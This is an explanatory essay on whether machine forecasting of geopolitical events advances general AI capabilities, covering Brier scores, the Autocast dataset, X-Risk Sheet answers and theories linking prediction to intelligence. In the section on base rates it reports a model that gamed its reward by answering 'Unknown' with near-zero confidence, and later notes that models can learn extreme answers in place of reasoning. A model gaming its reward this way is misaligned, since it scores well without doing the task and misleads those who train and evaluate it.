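# Does improving machine forecasting of near-term geopolitical events advance general AI capabilities?

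## What the question means and where it came from

Machine forecasting of geopolitical events uses AI systems to estimate how likely particular wars, elections, treaties or diplomatic crises are in the near future. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, want better machine forecasts because leaders who see a crisis coming may avoid rash decisions. Many of these researchers also want to avoid speeding up general AI capabilities, but a system that predicts world events well may need or acquire abilities useful for many other tasks. In an appendix to *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022) asked whether forecasting research has this side effect and left the question open.

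### Judgemental forecasting and the Brier score

In statistical forecasting, a model extrapolates a numerical series, such as monthly inflation, from its past values. People build the model but don't adjust its individual forecasts, which works well when the record is long and conditions stay much the same. In judgemental forecasting, a person or machine weighs news, background knowledge and arguments to estimate the probability of an event described in words. Forecasting near-term geopolitical events, meaning political, military or diplomatic outcomes that become known within days to about a year, mostly requires judgement because there are rarely many comparable past cases.

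The *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* of Good Judgment Open (GJ Open), a public forecasting website, includes the example question of whether North Korea would conduct a missile test before 1 January 2016. A forecaster might start from how often North Korea had tested missiles over similar periods, then adjust the probability as news arrives. Zou and colleagues give examples of reports that bore on the crowd's forecast for a later question about North Korean missiles: Kim Jong Un had visited a satellite launching ground, there had been hints of new nuclear tests at a meeting he attended, and a new launch was less powerful than the previous one. Forecasters can revise their probabilities until the question closes. The site's staff then determine the outcome, generally from outlets such as Reuters or the BBC, and don't count a test after the deadline.

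The usual measure of such forecasts is the Brier score, which began as a measure for weather forecasts. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, where 1 stands for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not, so a lower score is better. Suppose a forecaster gave the missile test a 75% chance and North Korea went ahead with it. On the scale that runs from 0 to 1, the score is

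(1 − 0.75)² = 0.0625.

Many tournaments instead compute the squared gap for every possible answer and add the results. The forecaster who gave "yes" 75% gave "no" 25%, so the score on this scale, which runs from 0 to 2, is

(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125.

Barbara Mellers and colleagues give this calculation in *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), a study of a forecasting tournament. If North Korea had not tested, the forecaster would have scored 0.5625 on the shorter scale and 1.125 on the longer one. Someone who answers 50% to every yes/no question scores 0.25 on the shorter scale and 0.5 on the longer one, so anyone comparing scores across papers has to check which scale each paper uses.

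GJ Open scores a forecaster for each day they have an active forecast, then averages the daily scores. If a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance for ten days and a 90% chance for the next ten, and the event happens, their daily scores are 0.32 and then 0.02 on the 0-to-2 scale, and their final score is 0.17. A forecaster who is confident in the right answer early therefore gets a better (lower) score than one who becomes confident late.

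Squaring the gap gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. If the true chance of an event is 75%, a forecaster who says 75% can expect a score of 0.1875 on the 0-to-1 scale, while one who exaggerates to 100% can expect a worse score of 0.25. Statisticians call scoring rules that reward honesty in this way strictly proper. The unsquared gap is not strictly proper, as Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds point out in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. For the same event, the honest forecaster would expect an average gap of 0.375 and the exaggerator only 0.25.

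A forecaster can score badly for two different reasons, poor calibration and poor accuracy. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. Accuracy, in the everyday sense, means giving more than 50% to events that happen and less than 50% to events that don't. Suppose there are 100 yes/no questions in two groups of 50, and 45 of the events in one group happen but only 5 in the other.

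| What the forecaster says | Calibrated? | On the right side of 50% | Brier score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on every question | Yes | Takes no side | 0.25 |
| 90% on one group, 10% on the other | Yes | 90 of 100 | 0.09 |
| 60% on one group, 40% on the other | No, too cautious | 90 of 100 | 0.18 |

The cautious forecaster has a good sense of which events are likely but gives probabilities too close to 50%. A statistician who noticed this pattern could halve that forecaster's score by changing every 60% to 90% and every 40% to 10%, without anyone learning anything new about the world. No such correction would help the forecaster who always says 50%, who is already perfectly calibrated and would have to find out which events are likely.

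### General capabilities and the safety-capabilities balance

Much of the vocabulary for asking about side effects comes from *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), a guide for researchers who want to reduce existential risk from AI, the risk of permanently curtailing humanity's potential. Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika also worked on the forecasting paper by Zou and colleagues. They use "general capabilities" to mean such things as a model's accuracy on typical tasks, its reasoning on typical problems, and its ability to make a series of decisions in typical environments. They specify "typical" because, by the no-free-lunch theorem, no learning method beats all others across every task one could define.

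Hendrycks and Mazeika explain the side effect with three models on a chart of safety against general capabilities. A researcher starts with model A and wants a better score on some measure of safety. Models B and C both score better, but B has the same general capabilities as A, while C is more capable. They call C's extra general ability a capabilities externality; a plainer word is spillover. They do not claim that spillover is bad in itself. A more capable model may avoid some failures, but it may also do more damage if it is misused or if people lose control of it. C's net effect on safety is therefore hard to judge, while B is more clearly an improvement.

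Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore argue that safety research should improve the safety-capabilities balance, meaning that it should raise safety by more than general progress would have raised it anyway. They recommend measuring first how far a method advances its safety goal, and then how it affects correlates of general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a large image-recognition test, or reward in Atari video games. For a language model, the natural equivalents would be tests of reasoning, knowledge and coding. Hendrycks and Mazeika apply the procedure to anomaly detection, in which a model flags inputs unlike those it knows. Ordinary image models that are more accurate also tend to detect anomalies better, but some methods improve detection without substantially raising accuracy, and those methods improve the balance.

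Forecasting is a harder case for this framework, which divides truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty. Under the framework, raising ordinary accuracy clearly advances general capabilities, and safety researchers are advised to work on calibration and honesty instead. But a Brier score combines accuracy and calibration, so a better score alone does not show why a machine's forecasts improved. The framework gives little cause for worry if someone corrected the machine's overcautious probabilities, but the gain looks more like model C if the machine now understands coalition politics or military logistics better.

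Some researchers object to the whole approach because they think safety work on advanced systems requires advanced systems, and that safety researchers must sometimes build the capabilities they need. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many safety problems can already be studied, and that safety researchers can leave general capabilities to the many people who work on them. But if so many others are advancing capabilities, a small contribution from forecasting research may change very little, which would weaken Hendrycks and Mazeika's own case for caution.

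### Why safety researchers took up forecasting

Safety researchers began to recommend forecasting as a problem for machine learning in 2021. They observed that a reliable AI system can still do great harm if the institution in charge of it makes bad decisions. Their precedent was nuclear weapons, which were dependable, but misunderstanding and political turbulence during the Cold War led to several close calls. Two kinds of tool might help leaders in such moments. One would estimate the chances of events over the next months or years, working faster than a human analyst and drawing on more sources than an analyst can read. The other would point out considerations the leaders had missed.

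Hendrycks and Mazeika took up the idea a year later under the name "ML for Improving Epistemics", meaning the use of machine learning to improve how people form and test their beliefs. They had in mind situations like the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which leaders with little foresight must decide quickly under pressure, perhaps on gut reaction. They suggested that advanced work in the area could one day produce superhuman forecasters of geopolitical events. In a rough table of research problems, they scored the area two out of three for importance, three for neglectedness and two for tractability. They also called it tentative, because it would be a less fruitful way to improve safety if spillover proved difficult to avoid. They gave no such warning for the other eleven research areas on their list.

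The benefit is also uncertain. Zou and colleagues note that forecasters have proved useful mainly for events with probabilities between about 5% and 95%, and that catastrophes often come from possibilities nobody thought to ask about. A leader who reads "3%" may act as though there were no danger, and one who reads "uncertain" may put off a decision that was easier to take early. These doubts matter because even a slight spillover would be hard to justify if the forecasts did not make anyone safer.

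### The Autocast dataset

Zou and colleagues built Autocast to test how well machines could forecast in 2022. It contained 6,707 questions from the public forecasting platforms Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and CSET Foretell. Politics was the largest category, at 31%, ahead of social issues, science and technology, and economics. The questions were true/false, multiple-choice or numerical, and 3,722 already had known answers.

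A model tested on past questions can remember the outcome from its training data instead of predicting it, a fault known as leakage. The researchers therefore assembled more than 200 gigabytes of news articles from 2016 to mid-2022, sorted by date, so that a model could search only what a human forecaster could have read at the time. They also split the questions by date, training models on those that closed or resolved before 11 May 2021 and testing them on those that closed or resolved after it. A random split could have tested a model on whether Donald Trump would win the 2020 election after training it on a question about President Biden's legislation, which gives away the answer.

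The main models were small by later standards. T5, a language model from Google, answered from what it had learned in training, with no access to the news. A version called FiD Static read the ten most relevant articles before answering. FiD Temporal read the top article from each day in turn, and learned from the human crowd's daily forecasts and the final outcomes.

| Forecaster | True/false, % correct | Multiple-choice, % correct |
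|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 22.1 |
| T5, largest version, no news | 60.0 | 26.8 |
| FiD Static, largest version | 65.4 | 35.8 |
| FiD Temporal, largest version | 62.9 | 36.9 |
| Human crowd | 92.4 | 81.0 |

The crowd's figures come from its last combined forecast before each question closed. Much of the uncertainty had often gone by then, so the 92% does not measure how well the crowd predicts events weeks ahead. The gap between the crowd and the machines is still very wide. Larger versions of T5 did no better than smaller ones, but FiD Static improved with size, which suggests that its larger versions made better use of the articles.

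To measure calibration, the researchers sorted forecasts into groups of 50 and compared the stated probabilities in each group with what happened. The largest FiD Static model had a calibration error of 40%, while the crowd's was 8%. FiD Temporal had an error of 17% but was about as accurate as FiD Static, so the crowd's daily forecasts seem to have mostly improved its calibration.

Zou and colleagues also observe that the same underlying model came close to human performance on other language tests, such as reading comprehension, after training on them. This could mean either that forecasting is a separate skill or that it requires more general ability than those tests did, which the models of 2022 lacked. The results are also out of date. Kučinskas and colleagues report that by early 2026 the best machine systems scored 0.103 in a continuing test called ForecastBench, which uses the 0-to-1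 Brier scale, where lower is better. That was close to the 0.086 of superforecasters, people whose tournament records put them in the top few per cent.

### Four questions that are often run together

Someone who asks whether forecasting research advances general capabilities may be asking whether people or models that do well on most mental tasks also forecast well. A strong correlation between the two would show that general ability helps with forecasting, but not that work on forecasting produces general ability, just as the height of basketball players does not show that basketball makes people taller.

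Transfer occurs when training a model on one task improves its performance on another that the training did not include. Researchers can test for it by training a model on forecasting questions and comparing its results in other areas, such as mathematics or coding, before and after. If those results improve, the training has probably changed the model's representations, meaning the learned information that is stored in its weights and used in all its tasks. Improving a forecasting system with better searches or a statistical correction of its probabilities, while the model's weights stay fixed, cannot produce this kind of transfer.

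Forecasting research could still produce methods that others reuse, even if the forecasting model itself improves at nothing else. A technique for finding the right news article might help a machine answer legal questions, and a way of learning from outcomes that arrive months later might help one plan projects. A before-and-after test of the forecasting model would miss these benefits. Autocast mostly borrowed methods rather than supplying them, taking its language models and search method from earlier research with other aims.

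Even detectable spillover could make no practical difference if AI developers would have made the same advance within weeks, or if the advance is tiny compared with their other work. How much spillover is acceptable also depends on how much the forecasts help safety, because Hendrycks and Mazeika propose weighing the two against each other.

Three views dominate the debate. The first is that forecasting near-term events is largely a separate skill, which researchers can improve with little or no spillover into general capabilities if they work on the system around a model. Zou and colleagues lean towards this view with some hesitation. The second is that predicting events across all of world affairs is an exercise of general intelligence, so a machine cannot become much better at it without becoming more capable elsewhere. The third is that spillover is real but too small, compared with the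 effect of what AI developers do anyway, to decide whether safety researchers should work on forecasting.

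## The view that forecasting is a separate skill and spillover can be avoided

The main source for this view is the X-Risk Sheet, a short questionnaire that Zou and colleagues completed in the supplement to the Autocast paper. Hendrycks and Mazeika designed the sheet to help researchers examine how their own work affects existential risk from AI. Some questions require a written answer, and others are ticked or left blank. Hendrycks and Mazeika caution that no single answer settles whether a project is relevant to reducing the risk.

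On the question of how work on forecasting improves safety more than general capabilities, Zou and colleagues wrote that the relation between forecasting and general capabilities was "currently unclear". But they offered two independent reasons to think that researchers could avoid spillover, one from human psychology and one from engineering.

### The argument from human forecasters

The argument about skill runs in four steps:

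1. Among people, IQ predicts forecasting ability only moderately, and hardly at all at the extremes.
2. People can partly learn to forecast.
3. Forecasting near-term geopolitical events is therefore a specific skill, largely separate from general cognitive ability.
4. A machine can therefore become much better at it without becoming much more capable at other things.

Zou and colleagues put forward the first three steps, though they say only that the evidence suggests the third. They don't state the fourth, but the argument depends on it because the worry is about machines.

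The case for treating forecasting as a separate skill is strongest for the habits that make a good forecaster. If a short course on starting from past frequencies and revising estimates in small steps improves someone's Brier score, it probably won't also make them better at algebra or programming. Such habits, and knowing how often ceasefires collapse or incumbents lose, may account for much of the difference between good and average forecasters. If so, a machine might learn them too and improve just as little in other areas.

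This is still weak evidence that forecasting is a specific skill. A moderate correlation with IQ suggests that general ability plays some part. The correlation may be weak at the extremes partly because the people there differ little from one another, which tends to shrink correlations. Learnable skills can also be broad. Children learn to read, for example, and reading helps them in almost every subject.

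The inference from people to machines is weaker still, because a correlation across people depends only on how they differ. Almost every adult understands how objects move, so this understanding explains little of why some people drive better than others. A machine that learned to drive from scratch would have to acquire it, and could then use it for other tasks. Similarly, nearly everyone who enters a forecasting tournament already knows that leaders have motives and that governments miss deadlines. That shared knowledge would not show up in a correlation between IQ and Brier scores, but a machine might have to learn it to forecast. The concern is smaller for a modern language model, which learns much of this from ordinary text before anyone trains it to forecast.

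Practice also affects people and machines differently. An adult's general intelligence changes little whatever they practise, so it isn't surprising if forecasters get better at forecasting without becoming more intelligent. But training a model on one task can change weights that it uses for all its other tasks.

Hendrycks and Mazeika describe the comparison with people as only "some evidence". They define general cognitive ability as the ability to solve abstract problems that need no expertise, which is narrower than what they mean by a model's general capabilities. A model that learned a lot of economics and military history from forecasting questions would do better on many typical tasks, even if it were no better at abstract puzzles.

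### Engineering a system without improving its representations

Zou and colleagues also suggested that researchers could concentrate on "engineering better forecasting systems rather than improving general representations", which they called potentially the more robust way to avoid spillover. For example, a team forecasting whether a ceasefire will hold could give a language model better-chosen articles and average ten of its estimates instead of using one. The forecasts would improve, but the model's weights would not change, and it would do no better on a mathematics exam. This would be true even if predicting ceasefires relied entirely on the model's general intelligence, because the team would only be making better use of the abilities the model already had. The strategy is more robust in the sense that it does not depend on what psychologists find out about IQ.

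Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside gave similar advice about another research area in a 2022 post in their "Pragmatic AI Safety" series. A machine that judges actions by their consequences must predict those consequences. They advised researchers to rely on models' existing predictive ability for this, rather than build better predictive models of the world.

Autocast shows that engineering and representations are harder to separate in practice. Zou and colleagues didn't test article search with a model whose weights were unchanged, so we can't tell from their results how much engineering alone improves forecasting. Search also helped larger versions of T5 more. Access to articles raised a combined score, with a maximum of 100, by 1.1 points for the smallest version, 3.7 for the middle one and 8.1 for the largest.

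A team that wants the best forecasts therefore has a reason to use or train a stronger model. Zou and colleagues expected better search methods to help, but they also thought that large improvements could come from models that made better use of the articles they retrieved. Drawing the right conclusion from several news reports is useful well beyond forecasting, so a model that became better at it would probably have better general representations.

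Even with fixed weights, engineering can have side effects beyond methods that others reuse, because developers may connect the forecasting system to an AI agent that makes plans. An agent planning a company's expansion could consult the system about elections and tariffs and choose better countries to invest in, even though neither model had learned anything new. Zou and colleagues allowed for something like this when they considered how their work might backfire. They cited the computer scientist Yann LeCun on the link between prediction and intelligence, and also wrote that better forecasting could increase "at least the raw power of AI systems".

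### The ticks and the blanks

Five of the tick-box questions bear on spillover.

| Question, in brief | Answer | Comment by Zou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Does the work strongly trade off against raw intelligence, other general capabilities or economic utility? | Blank | None |
| Does it advance tasks that capabilities researchers usually work on? | Blank | None |
| Does it help research towards general prediction, reasoning, planning or similar goals? | Tick | It helps with general prediction and therefore planning, but the predictions should be especially relevant to reducing existential risk |
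| Is the ability known to be highly predicted by general cognitive ability or educational attainment? | Blank | IQ is predictive, but "not overwhelmingly so" |
| Does it advance safety along with, or as a result of, other capabilities or the study of AI? | Tick | It advances the study of narrow AI systems |

The answers are consistent if taken literally, because the aptitude question is whether general ability *highly* predicts forecasting, and someone who thinks the relation is moderate can leave it blank. Zou and colleagues did not comment on educational attainment, which the question also covers.

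The tick for general prediction is harder to reconcile with the claim that forecasting is a specific skill, since it would be odd for progress in such a specific skill to improve planning. One possible explanation is that the skill is narrow but its results are widely useful. A planner who learns that a port strike is likely can make a better plan without becoming better at planning. This explanation is consistent with the claim that the model's general capabilities stay the same, but it implies that AI systems as a whole may become more powerful.

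That tick was also not routine. In their example sheets for earlier papers, Hendrycks and Mazeika left the same box blank where they thought the contribution was small or remote. One of those papers introduced Jiminy Cricket, a set of text adventure games for testing whether AI agents behave morally. The researchers had modified a popular software library to make a language model run faster. The sheet lists this as a contribution to capabilities research, but the box was left blank because other tools already gave similar speed-ups. By that standard, the tick for forecasting implies a more direct contribution.

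The comment beside the tick doesn't reduce the worry much. If the predictions are especially relevant to existential risk, the safety benefit may outweigh some spillover, but that relevance doesn't make the spillover any smaller.

The blank for trade-offs means that developers would sacrifice little by adopting better forecasting, so they are more likely to adopt it. But it has a similar drawback in that it rules out a simple defence that was available for adversarial training, a method that makes models harder to fool. That method lowered ordinary accuracy and raised costs, so Hendrycks and Mazeika could readily argue that it improved the balance between safety and capabilities.

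### When safety researchers should stop

Hendrycks and Mazeika encourage researchers to say what would change their minds. Zou and colleagues responded that safety researchers should stop working on forecasting if spillover turns out to be difficult to avoid "even while simply engineering better forecasting systems". Hendrycks and Mazeika had written only that the area would be less fruitful in that case.

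If training a model on forecasting questions also made it better at mathematics, that would count against the idea that forecasting is a separate skill. It would not trigger the rule, because researchers could still improve forecasts through engineering, without changing the model's weights. The rule would be triggered only if they found spillover from the engineering too. For example, a team might develop a search method that improves a fixed model's forecasts, then discover that it improves the model's answers in law and medicine just as much. If the team tried several other methods and each had the same side effect, spillover would look difficult to avoid.

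Zou and colleagues did not say how much spillover would be too much. If a search method lowered the Brier score by 10% and raised legal research scores by 2%, researchers might disagree about whether the side effect was negligible or a reason to stop.

They did not specify a measurement either. General tests of a model with fixed weights can't detect spillover from engineering, so researchers would have to test the whole system on other tasks or trace where other developers reuse its parts. Autocast provides no baseline even for spillover from training, because Zou and colleagues did not report how learning to forecast changed their models' results on other tests.

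They also didn't say who should make the judgement. Researchers complete X-Risk Sheets about their own work, and someone who has spent years on forecasting has an incentive to conclude that the spillover is small. The rule also allows work to continue while the amount of spillover is unclear. A more cautious rule would require researchers to show that spillover is small before continuing.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that machines have probably caught up with the best human forecasters on its test. Researchers therefore have far more progress to examine for side effects than they did in 2022.

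### What the researchers did afterwards

The worry about spillover was less prominent when members of the Autocast team and their colleagues later promoted machine forecasting. After the paper came a prize competition based on Autocast, and on its forum hrosspet (2022) asked in *Source of funding* who was paying for the awards. The organisers replied in January 2023 that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Hendrycks co-founded, would fund a $125,000 round if the grant-maker Open Philanthropy could not. They added that Open Philanthropy might prefer a contest at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, "to promote model development". This brief reply about funding is weak evidence of what the organisers thought about spillover, but a prize for accurate forecasts can reward a better-trained model as readily as a better search method, unless the rules exclude training.

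Hendrycks and Mazeika, with three colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, later announced a forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024). The bot closely followed the advice to engineer a system around an existing model, using OpenAI's GPT-4o without further training. They prompted the model to search for articles, list reasons for and against an event, and then check and adjust its probability estimate.

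The bot would be good evidence for the engineering strategy if it forecast as well as its makers claimed, but critics disputed that claim. Replying to a forum version of the announcement, *AI forecasting bots incoming*, they argued that the bot's search could return articles updated after the event. They also cited a replication in which the bot did worse than the human crowd, with a Brier score of 0.195 against the crowd's 0.141 on the 0-to-1 scale.

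Phan and colleagues did not discuss spillover, and they neither repeated nor withdrew the stopping rule. They warned that people may trust a machine's probabilities too readily and that forecasting can lead people to neglect unlikely catastrophes, two hazards Zou and colleagues had also listed. They mentioned that fine-tuning, meaning further training on forecasting, could make the bot far more accurate, but did not note that this would change the model's representations.

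They also hoped that such bots would be "quickly integrated into frontier AI models", the most capable models of the day. They may have meant only adding forecasts as an extra feature, since they went on to describe forecasts in chatbots, social media posts and news stories. But an AI company could also integrate forecasting by training its main model to forecast, and Zou and colleagues had proposed engineering so that safety researchers would not have to improve general models this way.

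## The view that predicting events is general intelligence at work

The opposing view is that forecasting world affairs well requires abilities that are useful almost everywhere. To judge whether a ceasefire will hold, a forecaster has to work out what each side wants, which reports to believe and how similar truces ended. Lawyers, investors and scientists reason in much the same way, so a machine that became much better at forecasting should become better at their work too. Zou and colleagues cited LeCun's remark that "prediction is the essence of intelligence" as a point against their own project.

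### What LeCun meant by prediction

Zou and colleagues didn't give a source for the remark, but LeCun made it repeatedly in lectures in the late 2010s. LeCun (2017) put a version of it on a slide about planning, with the explanation that an agent plans ahead by simulating the world. *How Could Machines Learn as Efficiently as Animals and Humans?* (2017), the Institute for Advanced Study's announcement of one of his lectures, is more cautious and says only that "one could argue" for the idea. The exact words are a slide heading in LeCun's *Energy-Based Approaches To Representation Learning* (2019), above the line "We learn models of the world by predicting".

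LeCun was explaining how machines might learn as quickly as animals do. Babies learn mostly by watching, without labelled examples, that unsupported objects fall. A machine could learn similarly if its developers hid part of the data and made it predict that part from the rest, a method called self-supervised learning. LeCun's examples were predicting missing words in a sentence and the next frames of a video, not elections or wars.

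He also showed how prediction can lead to competent action. He and his colleagues trained a model on overhead video of a highway to predict how nearby cars would move, then used its predictions to train a driving program that had never been on a road. Prediction alone wasn't enough, so they also penalised the program for leaving its lane, getting too close to other cars and entering situations the model could not predict.

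Language models are probably the best evidence for LeCun's claim. Developers first train them to predict words, and the models become able to translate, summarise and write code. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun told James Manyika of Google that he was surprised such a simple form of prediction worked so well for text (LeCun and Manyika, 2026).

Forecasting questions may teach a model much less than ordinary text does. In the 2019 slides, LeCun estimated that self-supervised learning gives a machine millions of bits of information per example, while reinforcement learning, which occasionally rewards the machine for doing well, gives only a few bits for some examples. The outcome of a yes/no forecasting question carries at most one bit, so the outcomes of 50,000 such questions would take up about six kilobytes, or two to three pages of plain text. But even a little information can improve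 a model substantially if it helps the model use what it already knows. Developers have greatly improved models' reasoning in mathematics and programming by rewarding correct final answers, although these rewards also carry little information.

LeCun has also described intelligence in terms closer to geopolitical forecasting. *LINK: AI Researcher Yann LeCun on AI function*, a forum post, quotes him telling The Register that intelligence can predict what will happen in the world more accurately and further ahead than others can. By that standard, a superhuman forecaster of wars and elections would be highly intelligent. A commenter on the post objected that prediction cannot solve causal problems. For example, a forecaster could predict wars well by noticing that embassies often send staff home beforehand, without knowing what causes wars or how to prevent them.

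LeCun told Manyika in 2026 that science and intelligence both depend on finding the information that helps with prediction and ignoring details that nobody can predict. An engineer can predict the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume without following each molecule. Similarly, someone forecasting a coup can't follow every officer, but might do well by asking whether the soldiers have been paid and whether the generals are quarrelling. A machine that could pick out the important facts in any subject would be generally capable. But a machine could also learn which facts matter for coups and nothing else. LeCun pointed out that the models that work well for proteins are specialised.

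### From Solomonoff's predictor to a definition of intelligence

Theoretical computer science makes the link between prediction and intelligence precise. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal method, now called Solomonoff induction, for predicting the next item in a sequence. It considers every computer program that could be generating the sequence and gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. As data arrive, it drops the programs that conflict with them. The prediction is the weighted average of what the remaining programs would produce next.

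Most people expect the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 to continue with 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) uses this example to show that people prefer simple explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. Solomonoff induction also favours 10, because it gives shorter programs more weight and the complicated formula needs a longer one. If that program were 20 bits longer, it would start with about a millionth of the simpler program's weight.

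Legg notes in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that this method quickly learns to make the best possible predictions for any sequence a program could generate, including sequences with an element of chance. Such a predictor would be general because almost any task can be written as a sequence. For example, given a list of mathematics problems, each followed by its answer, the predictor would eventually supply the next answer.

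Marcus Hutter extended the idea from prediction to action with AIXI, a theoretical agent that predicts the consequences of every possible course of action and chooses the one with the greatest expected reward. He and Shane Legg then defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their measure is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

which adds up an agent's results over every environment that a computer could simulate. Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, such as a game or a market. V is the total reward the agent can expect there, up to a maximum of 1, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simple environments therefore count for more. AIXI has the highest possible score.

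AIXI is essentially a universal predictor with a rule for choosing actions, so in this theory intelligence is mostly prediction, but an agent also needs goals and a way to pursue them. Legg and Hutter describe a very complex environment that gives the full reward whatever the agent does, so an agent that learned to predict it would get no extra reward.

The theory also depends on its preference for simplicity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. This objection has some force in politics, where the simplest account of why a government fell is not obviously the most likely. The measure is also difficult to turn into a practical test because a computer can approach its value but never calculate it exactly, as Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in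 *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

Prediction is closely linked to compression, which means storing information in less space. If a forecaster gives an event a probability of p and the event happens, an efficient code based on that forecast needs about −log₂ p bits to record it. That is one bit if the forecast was 50%, 0.15 bits if it was 90%, and 3.3 bits if it was 10%. Better forecasts therefore allow a shorter record of what happened. The length of this record is the logarithmic score, apart from sign and units. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes this score as an alternative to the Brier score that is more sensitive to extreme errors.

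Solomonoff's preference for short programs follows the same logic. A program that prints a trillion zeros can be very short because the sequence has a simple pattern, but a program that prints a long random sequence usually can't be much shorter than the sequence itself. The shortest program for some data therefore captures all the patterns in them, which a predictor needs. Practical compression methods find far fewer of these patterns. Legg mentions the Lempel-Ziv algorithm, the basis of many file-compression programs, as a general predictor that can learn some complex sequences but not others. Few people would call a file-compression program intelligent, so a machine's intelligence must depend on how well and how widely it predicts.

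### Why good forecasts may take little intelligence

No real machine can predict every computable sequence, as Legg proves for sequences of zeros and ones. For any predictor that a computer can run, there is a program that always outputs the opposite of what the predictor predicts next, so the predictor is wrong every time. Legg also proves that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to a given level of complexity must be about that complex itself. Predicting a very wide range of things is therefore hard, which fits the idea that a machine able to do it would be generally intelligent.

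Predicting one kind of sequence can be much easier. Legg describes a sequence that opens with a long random string, followed by zeros forever. The whole sequence is complex, but a program that always answers "0" makes no mistakes after the opening. Legg and Hutter make a similar point about Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. It scores very low on their measure because it can only play chess, and they rank it below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards.

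A machine that forecasts a few types of political event could be as narrow as Deep Blue. Suppose that 5% of national leaders leave office in a given quarter, and that a machine answers 5% for every leader. On the 0-to-1 scale, its expected Brier score is

0.05 × (1 − 0.05)² + 0.95 × (0 − 0.05)² = 0.0475.

The machine uses no information about any particular leader, yet its score looks excellent beside the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Suppose that, over 1,000 such forecasts, a better-informed forecaster can identify 100 leaders who are in trouble. Of these, 30 leave office, compared with 20 of the other 900.

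| Forecast | Knowledge required | Brier score (0 to 1) | Bits to record 1,000 outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for everyone | None | 0.25 | 1,000 |
| 5% for everyone | How often leaders leave | 0.0475 | 286 |
| 30% for leaders in trouble, 2.2% for the rest | Which leaders are in trouble | 0.0406 | 226 |
| Always certain and right | The future | 0 | 0 |

Forecasting 5% instead of 50% cuts the Brier score by about four-fifths and requires only the past frequency, or base rate. Insight into particular leaders can reduce only the remaining 0.0475, and in this example it lowers the score by less than 0.007. Even that gain might come from a list of scheduled elections. A low score is therefore poor evidence of general ability unless the machine clearly beats the base rate on many kinds of question.

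Defenders of the general-intelligence view can reply that finding the right base rate often takes judgement. Looking up how often leaders leave office is easy, but deciding which past cases resemble an unfamiliar crisis is much harder. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on questions with no fixed list of answers, such as which company the US government will buy a stake of more than 5% in by September 2025. A model can get half of yes/no questions right by guessing, but it can't do that with these. It can still learn shortcuts, however. When the researchers rewarded only a version of the Brier score, their model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time, so they added a reward for correct answers.

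### The hope that forecasting will train general reasoning

Chandak and colleagues argue that a strong forecaster must reason about uncertainty, seek information efficiently, and update its model of the world correctly as evidence arrives. They call these long-standing challenges in the quest for general intelligence, and suggest that training forecasting systems on a larger scale "may lead to emergent improvements" in these abilities, meaning improvements that occur without training each ability separately.

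One of the generated questions asks who will become Ukraine's prime minister. To answer it well, a machine might have to compare the candidates, look for reports that suggest who is more likely to be chosen, and revise its answer if a candidate withdraws. Similarly, a doctor making a diagnosis compares possible illnesses, orders the most informative test, and reconsiders when the result arrives.

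Chandak and colleagues suggest this but have not shown it, although they did find better calibration on some tests unrelated to forecasting. Their training also gave the model no practice at seeking information, because a separate search system selected up to five passages from news articles for it to use. Training that required a model to plan its own searches would better test their suggestion.

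Lee and colleagues also expect forecasting to help AI agents plan better, including in science. A research agent could estimate which experiments are likely to work before anyone pays for them, then learn from the results.

Lee and colleagues propose two ways to give agents this ability. An agent could consult a separate forecasting system, or developers could include forecasting in a language model's general training, so that the model learns to use probabilities throughout its reasoning. In the second approach, better general reasoning would be the purpose of the training rather than a side effect.

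Forecasting may nevertheless be a poor way to teach reasoning, for reasons Lee and colleagues also explain. They argue that in mathematics and programming, a model can hardly ever reach the correct answer without sound intermediate steps. In forecasting, a model that assigns a 99% probability for a bad reason gets an almost perfect score if the event happens, while a model that reasons carefully and assigns 70% scores worse. The careful model should do better over many new questions, but a model trained repeatedly on the same questions can learn to give extreme answers instead of reasoning about the evidence.

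Lee and colleagues therefore suggest extra rewards for sound reasoning and for good answers to related questions. For example, a model forecasting an election might also be rewarded for predicting who will lead the polls in October. If developers need these extra rewards, training on outcomes alone is less likely to improve general reasoning than Chandak and colleagues hope.

### World events as training data

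Forecasting also appeals to developers because the world keeps producing new questions. Detailed, correct reasoning for a forecast is hard to obtain, but reinforcement learning needs only the question and its outcome. Developers don't have to wait for the outcome, because they can use questions about events that have already happened but came after the model's knowledge ends.

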